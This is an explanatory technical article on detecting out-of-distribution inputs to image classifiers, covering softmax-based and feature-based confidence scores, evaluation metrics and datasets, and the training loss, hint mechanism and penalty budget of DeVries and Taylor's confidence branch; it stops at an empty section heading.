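# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a confidence branch trained inside a classifier

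## Unfamiliar inputs, confidence scores and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives inputs that differ in kind from its training data. Image classifiers need it because they can only choose from a fixed list of answers. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign a photograph of an apple to one of the ten. Most detectors give every input a confidence score and flag the inputs with low scores. A confidence branch, a small extra output added to the classifier and trained to estimate how reliable its answer is, can provide this score. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor proposed it for out-of-distribution detection in 2018. The branch learns from familiar data, and mainly from the classifier's mistakes there, so it is an open question whether its output means anything for unfamiliar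 data. Judging this requires knowing where class probabilities come from, which simpler scores the branch competes with, and how success is usually measured.

### From an image to a class

Consider a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its layers turn the pixels of an image into a vector of activations $z$, the penultimate features. The class head, here a single final layer, multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class:

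$$v = Wz + b$$

The result is one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

The ten probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the classifier's answer is the class with the largest.

This formula has no option for "none of these", so the apple's probability must be divided among the ten known classes. The split is seldom even, although 10% for each class would be a recognisable sign of trouble. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the exponential grows so fast that a modest lead among the logits becomes a large lead among the probabilities. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the winner 73%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the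 top class received 91% on average.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits. Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and an image produces the logits 6, 2 and 1. The probability of "cat" is then 97.6%. A second image with the logits 1, −3 and −4 gets the same probabilities, even though the network responded to it much more weakly, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. A CIFAR-10 classifier gave one of its own test images a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. A score that keeps the size of the logits was 11.19 for the test image and 7.11 for the house number.

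### Scores from an ordinary classifier

A post-hoc score uses an already trained classifier and requires no change to its training. Six such scores are often compared with the confidence branch. In all the formulas below, a higher score means a more familiar input.

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, which often ranks inputs well even though its absolute value is misleading. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's test, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave photographs of scenes an average MSP of 72%, but a random CIFAR-10 image still scored higher than a random scene 95% of the time. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found in their own data that very confident networks produce probabilities so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of them to exactly 1, which erases the order among those inputs.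 This makes the baseline look worse than it is, so they recommend 64-bit precision.

The maximum logit, $\max_k v_k$, is the largest output of the class head before softmax, so it keeps the size that softmax removes. The two cat images above score 6 and 1. The maximum logit ignores all the other logits.

The energy score uses all of them. Liu and colleagues define the free energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{v_k/T}$$

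where $T$ is a constant, usually 1, and take $-E(x)$ as the confidence score. The cat images get 6.02 and 1.02, very near their maximum logits, since the largest term dominates the sum. At $T=1$ the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus this score. Both quantities tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of what separates familiar from unfamiliar. That is Liu and colleagues' argument against softmax.

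ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It divides the logits by a large temperature $T$, which flattens the probabilities, and nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x;T)\big)$$

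The score is the top probability of the altered image, $\max_k p_k(\tilde{x};T)$. This alteration tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Besides the logits, ODIN needs the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, so each image requires a backward pass and a second forward pass. One CIFAR-10 experiment with ODIN used $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0012$.

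The Mahalanobis distance leaves the class head out altogether. From the penultimate features of the training images one computes the mean $\mu_k$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units that allow for how much the features normally vary:

$$-\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

Nearest-neighbour distance uses the same features but makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. The method stores the features of the training images and scores a new input by $-\lVert z - z_{(k)}\rVert$, where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest stored vector. A confidence branch usually starts from these penultimate features too, but it learns during training how to turn them into a score.

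### Three tasks for one score

People ask a confidence score to do at least three things, and a score that does one of them well may do another badly.

OOD detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that earlier work had not formally defined the term, and they supplied a definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. Roughly, a distribution is out-of-distribution if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. In most tests, the OOD inputs are images of classes that the classifier never learned. By this convention, a blurred photograph of a dog is still in-distribution (ID) for the CIFAR-10 classifier, because "dog" remains a correct answer.

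Failure detection means identifying the classifier's wrong answers, whatever the cause. These include every answer to an OOD input, because the correct class is not one the classifier can choose, as well as errors on familiar inputs, such as a dog classified as a cat. Jaeger and colleagues argue that most work on OOD detection gives failure detection as its purpose but measures something else. The usual test gives a confidence score credit for accepting the misclassified dog, because the dog is a familiar input.

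A confidence score is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers with a stated confidence of 80% are correct 80% of the time. The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 15 bins.

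The invented scores below, for ten images shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier, pull the three tasks apart.

| Image | The classifier's answer | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (ID) | right | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ship (ID) | right | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| House number (OOD) | wrong | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Truck (ID) | right | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Horse (ID) | right | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Bird (ID) | right | 0.70 | 0.85 |
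| Apple (OOD) | wrong | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Dog (ID) | wrong: "cat" | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Mountain (OOD) | wrong | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Brick wall (OOD) | wrong | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Score B separates the two groups perfectly, since every ID image scores higher than every OOD image. However, its highest value is for the dog, the only ID image that the classifier gets wrong. Score A is lower for the dog than for any correctly classified image, but it is 0.96 for the house number.

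Score A is also close to calibrated on average for the six ID images, with a mean of 0.85 and a classifier accuracy of 83% (five of six). Once the four OOD images are included, the mean is 0.75 but the accuracy is 50%, so the score is no longer calibrated. Halving every value of score A would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. A constant score of 0.83 would be calibrated on the ID images but useless for choosing among them. Jaeger and colleagues point out that anyone who only wants to filter out low-confidence cases needs just the ranking. They can choose the cut-off on held-out data even if the scores are not calibrated.

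The same separations appear in real networks. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), adding a calibration term to the training loss improved calibration on familiar data but did not improve OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared MSP with energy on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, using wildlife and plant photographs from iNaturalist as OOD inputs. Energy detected OOD inputs better because it placed misclassified familiar images closer to correctly classified ones than MSP did, while the OOD images stayed about as far from the correct ones. That is worse for someone who wants to reject every wrong answer. Xia and Bouganis had expected something like this because training fits the softmax probabilities to the chance that each class is correct, and a score that moves away from them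 loses some of that information.

Changes to training can also improve a classifier on one task and worsen it on another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its maximum softmax probability (MSP) was worse at ranking correct answers above errors. A confidence branch also changes training, so its effect on one task is weak evidence of its effect on the others.

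### AUROC, FPR95 and AURC

A detector accepts inputs whose scores reach a threshold and flags the rest. The three common metrics differ in how they handle the threshold and in what counts as a mistake.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The six ID and four OOD images in the table form 24 ID-OOD pairs. Under score A, two ID images score higher than the house number, five score higher than the apple, and all six score higher than the mountain and the brick wall. The ID image therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 79%. Under score B, the ID image scores higher in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 100%.

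FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only six ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold for score A falls to the dog's 0.60. The detector then also accepts the house number and the apple, giving an FPR95 of 50%. For score B, FPR95 is 0%.

One metric can improve while the other gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% but AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. This can happen because FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

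Unlike those two metrics, AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, depends on whether the classifier's answers are right. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, risk is the error rate among the accepted ones, and AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage. For score A, accepting one more image at each step down the table gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 1/2, with a mean of 0.256. (Published code interpolates between the steps, which matters only for samples as small as this.) Score B ranks the dog first, so the error rate starts at 1, and the mean is 0.406. Even a perfect ranking of these ten images would score 0.177, because half of the answers are wrong and full coverage includes them. AURC therefore reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the score. Jaeger and colleagues prefer it for that reason, since a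 method that alters training may create the errors it then detects.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ID against OOD (higher is better) | 79% | 100% |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 50% | 0% |
| AURC, all ten images (lower is better) | 0.256 | 0.406 |
| AURC without the misclassified dog (lower is better) | 0.228 | 0.141 |

The last row follows Jaeger and colleagues, who leave misclassified ID images out of tests with new classes to keep the focus on those classes. Here, leaving them out reverses the result. Li and colleagues keep those images in, count every accepted OOD input as an error, and measure coverage over the ID inputs alone. AURC figures from different papers, usually multiplied by 1,000, are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same rules.

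FPR95 has a similar problem. Liang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Taken literally, their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. For score A that rate is 67% instead of 50%, because to catch the house number at 0.96 the detector must also flag the truck, the horse, the bird and the dog. Setting a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs requires only ID data, whereas setting one that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of OOD inputs. Swapping the positive class doesn't change AUROC if the sign of the score is also reversed, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note.

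### The standard test datasets

In almost all the experiments, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, then mix that dataset's test images with images from other datasets and measure how well the score tells them apart. The usual training sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and the same number of images as CIFAR-10, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A dataset such as SVHN can be the familiar data in one experiment and the unfamiliar data in another.

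How hard the test is depends on the pairing, and Zhang and colleagues sort the pairings into two groups.

| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR datasets, the near-OOD and far-OOD groups are based on image content. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection and both show single objects, so an image from the other set differs mainly in its class, while a handwritten digit differs in almost every respect. ImageNet's classes are too varied for this rule, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The near-OOD group is not always harder, since on CIFAR-100 MSP does slightly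 better on it than on the far-OOD group.

Older results call for some caution because of problems with both the test images and the tuning. Two popular OOD sets, resized versions of LSUN (scenes) and Tiny ImageNet, contain visible resizing artefacts, so a detector can separate them without responding to unfamiliar content. Zhang and colleagues exclude these resized sets, and they also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images whose content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature and step size on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset and then tested on the rest of it, so they tuned the detector on the same kind of images they tested it on. Zhang and colleagues tune on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the test.

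## The confidence branch and the loss that trains it

Post-hoc scores use a trained classifier without changing it. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, instead change the training so that the network outputs a confidence value along with its answer. Training images are labeled with their correct class but not with how confident the network should be, so DeVries and Taylor use a loss that becomes smaller when the network outputs low confidence for images it would otherwise get wrong.

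### A second output beside the class head

The confidence branch takes the same penultimate features as the class head and passes them through one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before. The last layer has a single output $u$, and a sigmoid function maps it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The simplest branch has one layer, so $u$ is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. For a network with 512 penultimate features, this adds 513 parameters, compared with 5,130 in a ten-class head. A third-party implementation, Nielsen's *Source code for neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*, requires one more output than there are classes and applies the sigmoid to the extra one. A branch can also be deeper. DeVries and Taylor gave it a hidden layer of 100 units in a small test on two-dimensional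 points.

Using the MSP as $c$, instead of adding a confidence branch, can prevent training from converging, even though the MSP is also a number between 0 and 1. In *Confidence Adaptive Regularization for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Lu, Bo and He (2021) used a close relative of DeVries and Taylor's loss to train classifiers on images, some of which had wrong labels. When they replaced the branch with the MSP in one comparison, training converged only in the two easiest settings. Their explanation is that the confidence term interferes with the class probabilities when both depend on the same output.

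Sharing the features can also cause problems. In *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) trained a translation system with the same loss, giving each translated word its own confidence value. They found that predicting both the word and the confidence from the top layer overburdened that layer, so they fed the branch an average of the lowest three of the decoder's six layers. In image classifiers, the branch still usually uses the penultimate features.

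### Hints at a price

DeVries and Taylor compare the loss to an exam in which a student may ask for hints but loses a few marks for each one. The best strategy is to answer the familiar questions unaided and ask for hints on the doubtful ones. The examiner can then tell from the hints where the student was unsure, without having to ask.

For the network, a hint is a share of the correct label mixed into its prediction. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the class head gives to class $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. During training, the loss uses the adjusted probabilities

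$$p'_i = c \cdot p_i + (1-c)\,y_i$$

Suppose the classifier is given an image of a dog and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 in total to the other eight classes. If the branch outputs $c = 0.4$, the label makes up 0.6 of the mixture. The adjusted probability of "dog" is then $0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.68$, and the probability of "cat" falls to $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$.

The task loss is the usual one for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, but computed from $p'$. On its own it would be smallest at $c = 0$, where the network simply receives the answer every time. DeVries and Taylor therefore add a penalty, $-\log c$, with a weight $\lambda$:

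$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p'_{\text{true}} - \lambda \log c$$

The two extremes are easy to read off. As $c$ approaches 1, $p'$ becomes $p$ and the penalty vanishes, which leaves ordinary training. As $c$ approaches 0, $p'$ becomes the correct label and the task loss vanishes, but the penalty grows without limit. In between, a lower $c$ trades one kind of loss for the other. These are the figures for the dog with $\lambda = 0.1$:

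| Confidence value $c$ | Adjusted probability of "dog" | Task loss | Weighted penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hint) | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Using most of the label as a hint lowers the total loss here, but it would raise the loss for a ship that the classifier already recognises with 99% probability. The task loss for that image is only 0.01 without a hint, and the penalty at $c = 0.4$ alone would be nine times as large.

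Training adjusts the branch's weights to reduce the loss, so $c$ falls for images where a hint lowers the loss by more than the penalty for using it adds. The network doesn't decide to ask for help, so the analogy is only partial. After training, there are no labels to mix in and so no hints. The unadjusted probabilities $p$ give the answer, and $c$ serves as the score. Researchers still train classifiers this way, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares the method with two others.

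### The best confidence value for one image

DeVries and Taylor describe this trade-off in words. The value of $c$ that minimises the loss follows from their equations by basic calculus.

Write $p$ for the probability that the class head gives to the correct class. The adjusted probability of that class is $cp + 1 - c$, or $1 - c(1-p)$, so the loss for the image is

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = -\log\big(1 - c(1-p)\big) - \lambda \log c$$

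Its slope with respect to $c$ is zero where

$$\frac{1-p}{1 - c(1-p)} = \frac{\lambda}{c}$$

The left side is what a slightly lower $c$ would save in task loss, and the right side is what it would add in penalty. Solving for $c$, and remembering that it cannot exceed 1, gives

$$c^* = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p)}\right)$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$, the default in Nielsen's code, $c^*$ is 1 whenever $p$ is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, about 0.91, so the image gets no hint. Below that level, substituting $c^*$ into the adjusted probability always gives $1/(1+\lambda)$, so the hint raises the probability of the correct class to about 91% however low it was. A harder image needs a larger hint, and so a smaller $c^*$. The dog with $p = 0.2$, in the third row of the table, has $c^* = 0.11$. Even when $p$ is 0, $c^*$ is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, about 0.09.

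### Groups of images that look alike

The formula for one image assumes that the branch can fit each image separately. But the branch receives only the features, so it outputs the same confidence value for a mislabelled or misread image as for a correct one with the same features.

Take 100 training images with practically identical features. The class head gives "cat" nearly 100% for all of them, but only 90 are cats, and the other 10 are dogs in an unusual pose. For the cats, $p$ is close to 1, so the task loss is close to zero whatever $c$ is. For the dogs, $p$ is close to 0 and the task loss is $-\log(1-c)$. All 100 images incur the penalty. If $e$ is the fraction that the classifier gets confidently wrong, the average loss is

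$$-e\log(1-c) - \lambda\log c$$

The slope is zero where $e/(1-c) = \lambda/c$, which gives

$$c^* = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + e}$$

The 10 dogs pull $c$ down and the penalty pulls it up. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $e = 0.1$ the two balance at 0.5. Other error rates and weights give the following values:

| Error rate in the group | Probability of being correct | Best $c$, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Best $c$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Best $c$, $\lambda = 1$ |
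|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Real classifiers are not always certain. If the class head gave "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% for the same 100 images, the best $c$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ would be about 0.42 instead of 0.50, because hints would also slightly reduce the loss on the cats. So $c$ depends on the distribution of $p$ within a group, and only roughly on the error rate.

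DeVries and Taylor tested the branch on 500 two-dimensional points in an XOR pattern, where opposite corners of a square share a class, with varying amounts of noise. As expected, the branch gave low values along the boundaries, where points of both classes overlapped, and high values where only one class occurred. The lowest values rose as they added noise. This fits the formula, because their training procedure raises $\lambda$ when the penalty exceeds a fixed budget, and a larger $\lambda$ raises $c$ at every error rate above zero.

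Evidence also comes from translation. Lu, Zeng and colleagues had two students mark each word in the Chinese-to-English translations of 250 sentences as right or wrong. A correctly translated word had a higher confidence value than a mistranslated one 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the MSP. So on familiar kinds of input, this loss can teach a branch to find mistakes that the class probabilities miss.

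### An error estimate without a fixed scale

The confidence value $c$ is a rescaled estimate of the error rate, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the scale. In the idealised case, $c = 0.5$ means that the error rate equals $\lambda$, so it usually doesn't mean that half the answers are wrong. In the group of 100 images above, $c$ was 0.5 and 90% of the answers were right. With a very small $\lambda$, the same value of $c$ could belong to a group with 99% right, and with $\lambda = 1$ to one with none right.

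The comparison with a loss that does yield probabilities shows where this comes from. Suppose wrong answers cost $-\log(1-c)$ and right answers cost $-\log c$. A group with error rate $e$ would then have the average loss

$$-e\log(1-c) - (1-e)\log c$$

which is smallest at $c = 1-e$, the probability of being correct. The hint loss has the constant $\lambda$ in the place of $1-e$, because the penalty applies equally to right and wrong answers. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) applies the idea to language models that learn to state their confidence, and derives conditions under which the expected reward rises until the stated confidence reaches the probability of being correct and falls after that. The hint loss has a single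 best value as well, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ that value matches the probability of being correct only at error rates of 0% and 90%.

Predicting a number instead of a class allows a similar discount on the loss without this problem. In the method of Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, a network predicts a value $\hat{y}$ and also a log-variance $s$, and its loss for one example is

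$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat{y})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s$$

A large $s$ reduces the squared-error term, much as a hint reduces the task loss, and the second term penalizes a large $s$. For a group of similar inputs, the best $e^s$ equals their mean squared error, so the output has a definite meaning. Kendall and Gal stress that this reduction follows from a probabilistic model of the errors. DeVries and Taylor acknowledge the resemblance but consider these regression losses a poor fit for classification. The weight on the penalty term is a free parameter in DeVries and Taylor's loss, whereas the probabilistic model fixes it in Kendall and Gal's.

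In practice, the scale is partly a matter of convenience. DeVries and Taylor chose their budget so that the best threshold for separating familiar from unfamiliar images would lie near 0.5, which they considered intuitive for users. Code details can also affect the scale. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.conf*, part of a library of OOD detectors, sums the task loss over all the images in a batch but averages the penalty. With 128 images per batch and the library's default weight of 1, the effective $\lambda$ in the equations is 1/128, or about 0.008. A group with 1% errors would then get a best $c$ of 0.44, compared with 0.91 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

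This does not necessarily harm a detector that only ranks inputs, because for any fixed $\lambda$ the value $\lambda/(\lambda+e)$ falls as the error rate $e$ rises. The scale of $c$ matters when someone reuses one trained network's threshold on another, or shows $c$ to a user as a percentage.

### No term for unfamiliar inputs

The loss is computed only on training images, each with a known class. CIFAR-10 has no apple class, so training a classifier on it does not directly raise or lower the confidence value for a photograph of an apple. Two branches that give the same outputs on all the training images have the same loss, even if one outputs 0.05 for apples and the other 0.99.

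A branch with one layer gives the apple a low $c$ if the apple's features are similar, along the branch's learned direction, to those of training images that the classifier tends to get wrong. This might happen if the apple weakly activates the features of several classes, as an ambiguous animal does. But the apple's features might instead resemble those of an easy class, and $c$ would then be high.

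DeVries and Taylor expect $c$ to be low on OOD inputs by analogy with people, who are generally less confident in unfamiliar situations. They conclude that a model with well-calibrated confidence should also be able to identify OOD inputs. The derivation gives a reason for $c$ to be low where the classifier makes mistakes on training data. Expecting it to be low on OOD inputs as well requires an assumption about how the branch generalises, which only tests on OOD data can support.

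### Hints weaken learning from hard images

The class head trains on the adjusted probabilities too, so hints change the classifier as well as measure its weaknesses. The size of the effect follows from the gradient, which says how strongly an image pushes the weights during training. In ordinary training, the slope of the task loss with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\big(-\log p\big) = -\frac{1}{p}$$

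The lower the probability of the correct class, the harder the push to raise it. With a hint, the slope becomes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\Big(-\log(cp+1-c)\Big) = -\frac{c}{cp+1-c}$$

At $p = 0.1$ and $c = 0.1$, the first expression gives −10 and the second about −0.11, which is 91 times weaker. When most of the prediction comes from the label, raising the network's own probability above 10% hardly changes the loss. These values are typical for a hard image, since the $c$ that minimizes the loss for $p = 0.1$ at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.101.

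The weights feel this push through the logits, and Lu, Bo and He derive the corresponding result for those. The hint multiplies the ordinary gradient on every logit by

$$\frac{p}{p - 1 + 1/c}$$

This factor is 1 when $c = 1$ and approaches 0 as $c$ does. At $p = c = 0.1$ it is 0.011, the same 91-fold reduction. If $c$ takes its best value for each image, the gradient on the correct class's logit simplifies from $-(1-p)$ to $-\lambda p$ wherever the network uses a hint. For $\lambda = 0.1$:

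| Probability of the correct class | Best $c$ | Gradient on its logit, ordinary training | Gradient on its logit, with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | −0.50 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | −0.10 | −0.09 |

In ordinary training, the images that the classifier gets most wrong affect it most, whereas with the hint loss those images have almost no effect and the ones it nearly gets right have the most. The total loss from an image that the classifier gets completely wrong is also limited to about 0.34 at $\lambda = 0.1$, while the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

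This is an advantage when the label is wrong. Lu, Bo and He replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. An ordinary classifier at first predicted the true classes of the mislabelled images, but gradually memorised the false labels because the correctly labelled images no longer produced much gradient. The hint loss kept the gradients from the false labels small. With 80% of the labels corrupted, their method, without its separate label-correction step, reached 76.9% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, compared with 53.8% for ordinary training. Some of the gain may come from a different learning-rate schedule.

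However, the loss cannot distinguish a wrong label from a right label on a difficult image. A correctly labelled dog in an unusual pose loses its influence on the classifier just as a mislabelled image does. DeVries and Taylor observed that networks sometimes relied on hints instead of learning complicated class boundaries, so they give hints on only half the images in each batch. Lu, Zeng and colleagues had the same problem in translation and adopted the same remedy. *Power Pooling Operators and Confidence Learning for Semi-Supervised Sound Event Detection* (2020) describes a system that avoids the problem. It trains the network that recognises sounds first, then freezes it and trains the confidence branch alone for five epochs (passes through the training data), so the hints cannot affect what the recogniser learns.

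## Keeping the confidence value informative during training

The hint loss has a best confidence value for every image, but a network trained on this loss alone can still produce an uninformative confidence score. DeVries and Taylor found that the confidence value often drifted to 1 for all images, that large networks stopped making the training errors the branch learns from, and that networks sometimes relied on hints instead of learning to classify the images. They addressed each problem with a small change to the training procedure.

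### A budget for the penalty

The formula for groups of similar images predicts the drift to 1. The best value for a group is $c^* = \lambda/(\lambda+e)$, where $e$ is the share of the group that the classifier gets confidently wrong. As training goes on, $e$ falls, so with a fixed $\lambda$ the best $c$ approaches 1.

DeVries and Taylor adjust $\lambda$, the coefficient of the confidence penalty $-\log c$, during training. They set a budget $\beta$, a target for the average penalty, and compare the penalty with it after each weight update. If the penalty is above the budget, they raise $\lambda$, which increases the loss from using hints and pushes $c$ up. If it is below, they lower $\lambda$. They used $\beta = 0.3$ for all their networks, which holds the geometric mean of $c$ at $\exp(-0.3)$, or about 0.74.

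They do not say how much to change $\lambda$. Nielsen's code starts at 0.1, divides $\lambda$ by 1.01 when the penalty is below the budget, and divides it by 0.99 otherwise. Each update changes $\lambda$ by about 1%, so about 230 updates in the same direction change it by a factor of ten. With the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128, that takes about three-fifths of an epoch, so $\lambda$ can follow the error rate closely. According to aivclab's *neodroidvision.classification.loss_functions.confidence_loss*, the code uses the network's training mode to determine when to update $\lambda$, and users have to switch the mode on and off themselves. If they forget to switch it off for validation, the validation images will change $\lambda$ too.

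Suppose that all images had the same error rate and that every image could get a hint. Solving $\lambda/(\lambda+e) = \exp(-\beta)$ gives the weight that keeps the penalty on budget:

$$\lambda = \frac{e}{\exp(\beta)-1} \approx 2.86\,e \quad \text{for } \beta = 0.3$$

The weight has to fall in proportion to the error rate, and the weighted penalty for a hint falls with it. The last column below gives this penalty for a hint that supplies half of the prediction.

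| Error rate | Best $c$ with $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1 | $\lambda$ that holds $c$ at 0.74 | Price of a hint with $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.0029 | 0.0020 |

DeVries and Taylor found that the exact budget made little difference to OOD detection for values between about 0.1 and 1.0, a wide range that corresponds to geometric means from 0.90 down to 0.37. This may be because the best $c$ in the formula depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $\lambda$, so changing the budget raises or lowers all the values without changing their order, at least as long as the classifier's errors stay the same.

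In *Confidence of Out-of-Distribution for Tensorflow*, Janus-Shiau reports that an unofficial version of the method, tested on handwritten digits, was too sensitive to the weight of the penalty, "even using the budget". However, Janus-Shiau describes the budget rule in reverse, with the weight $\lambda$ decreasing when the penalty exceeds the budget. Such a rule would drive $c$ to one extreme or the other, because a smaller $\lambda$ lowers $c$, which raises the penalty and so lowers $\lambda$ again. The budget code was still unreleased, so it is unclear whether the reversed rule contributed to the sensitivity.

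### A fixed budget on noisy data

In their XOR experiment, DeVries and Taylor kept the budget at 0.3 while they added noise to the points. The network had three layers of 100 units, followed by a class head and a confidence branch, each with another hidden layer of 100 units. They trained it for 30 epochs in batches of 10.

The lowest confidence values rose with the noise, so the branch became less emphatic about the ambiguous regions just as these regions grew.

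The size of the effect follows from the budget. Let $q$ be the share of points in the noisy regions, and suppose that $c$ is 1 everywhere else. The noisy points then account for the whole penalty, so $q \cdot (-\log c) = \beta$, and their confidence value is

$$c = \exp(-\beta/q)$$

With a budget of $\beta = 0.3$, this is 0.05 if a tenth of the points are in noisy regions, 0.22 if a fifth are, and 0.55 if half are. Raising the budget to 1 would lower the last figure to 0.14. DeVries and Taylor conclude that noisier datasets may need a larger budget to keep $c$ near 0 for misclassified and OOD inputs. In further runs they varied the noise and the budget together, and the low-confidence area tended to spread until it covered most or all of the noisy regions.

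Bayer, Münch and Arens (2020) nevertheless used a budget of 0.3 on quite different data. In *Image-based OoD-Detector Principles on Graph-based Input Data in Human Action Recognition*, they applied it to a network that recognises actions such as walking from sequences of skeleton poses. Their ordinary classifier was right only 74% of the time, so a larger budget may have been appropriate.

All the difficulty in the XOR data comes from overlapping classes. The experiment supports the claim that $c$ tracks ambiguity among familiar points, but it does not test points unlike the training data.

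### When the training errors run out

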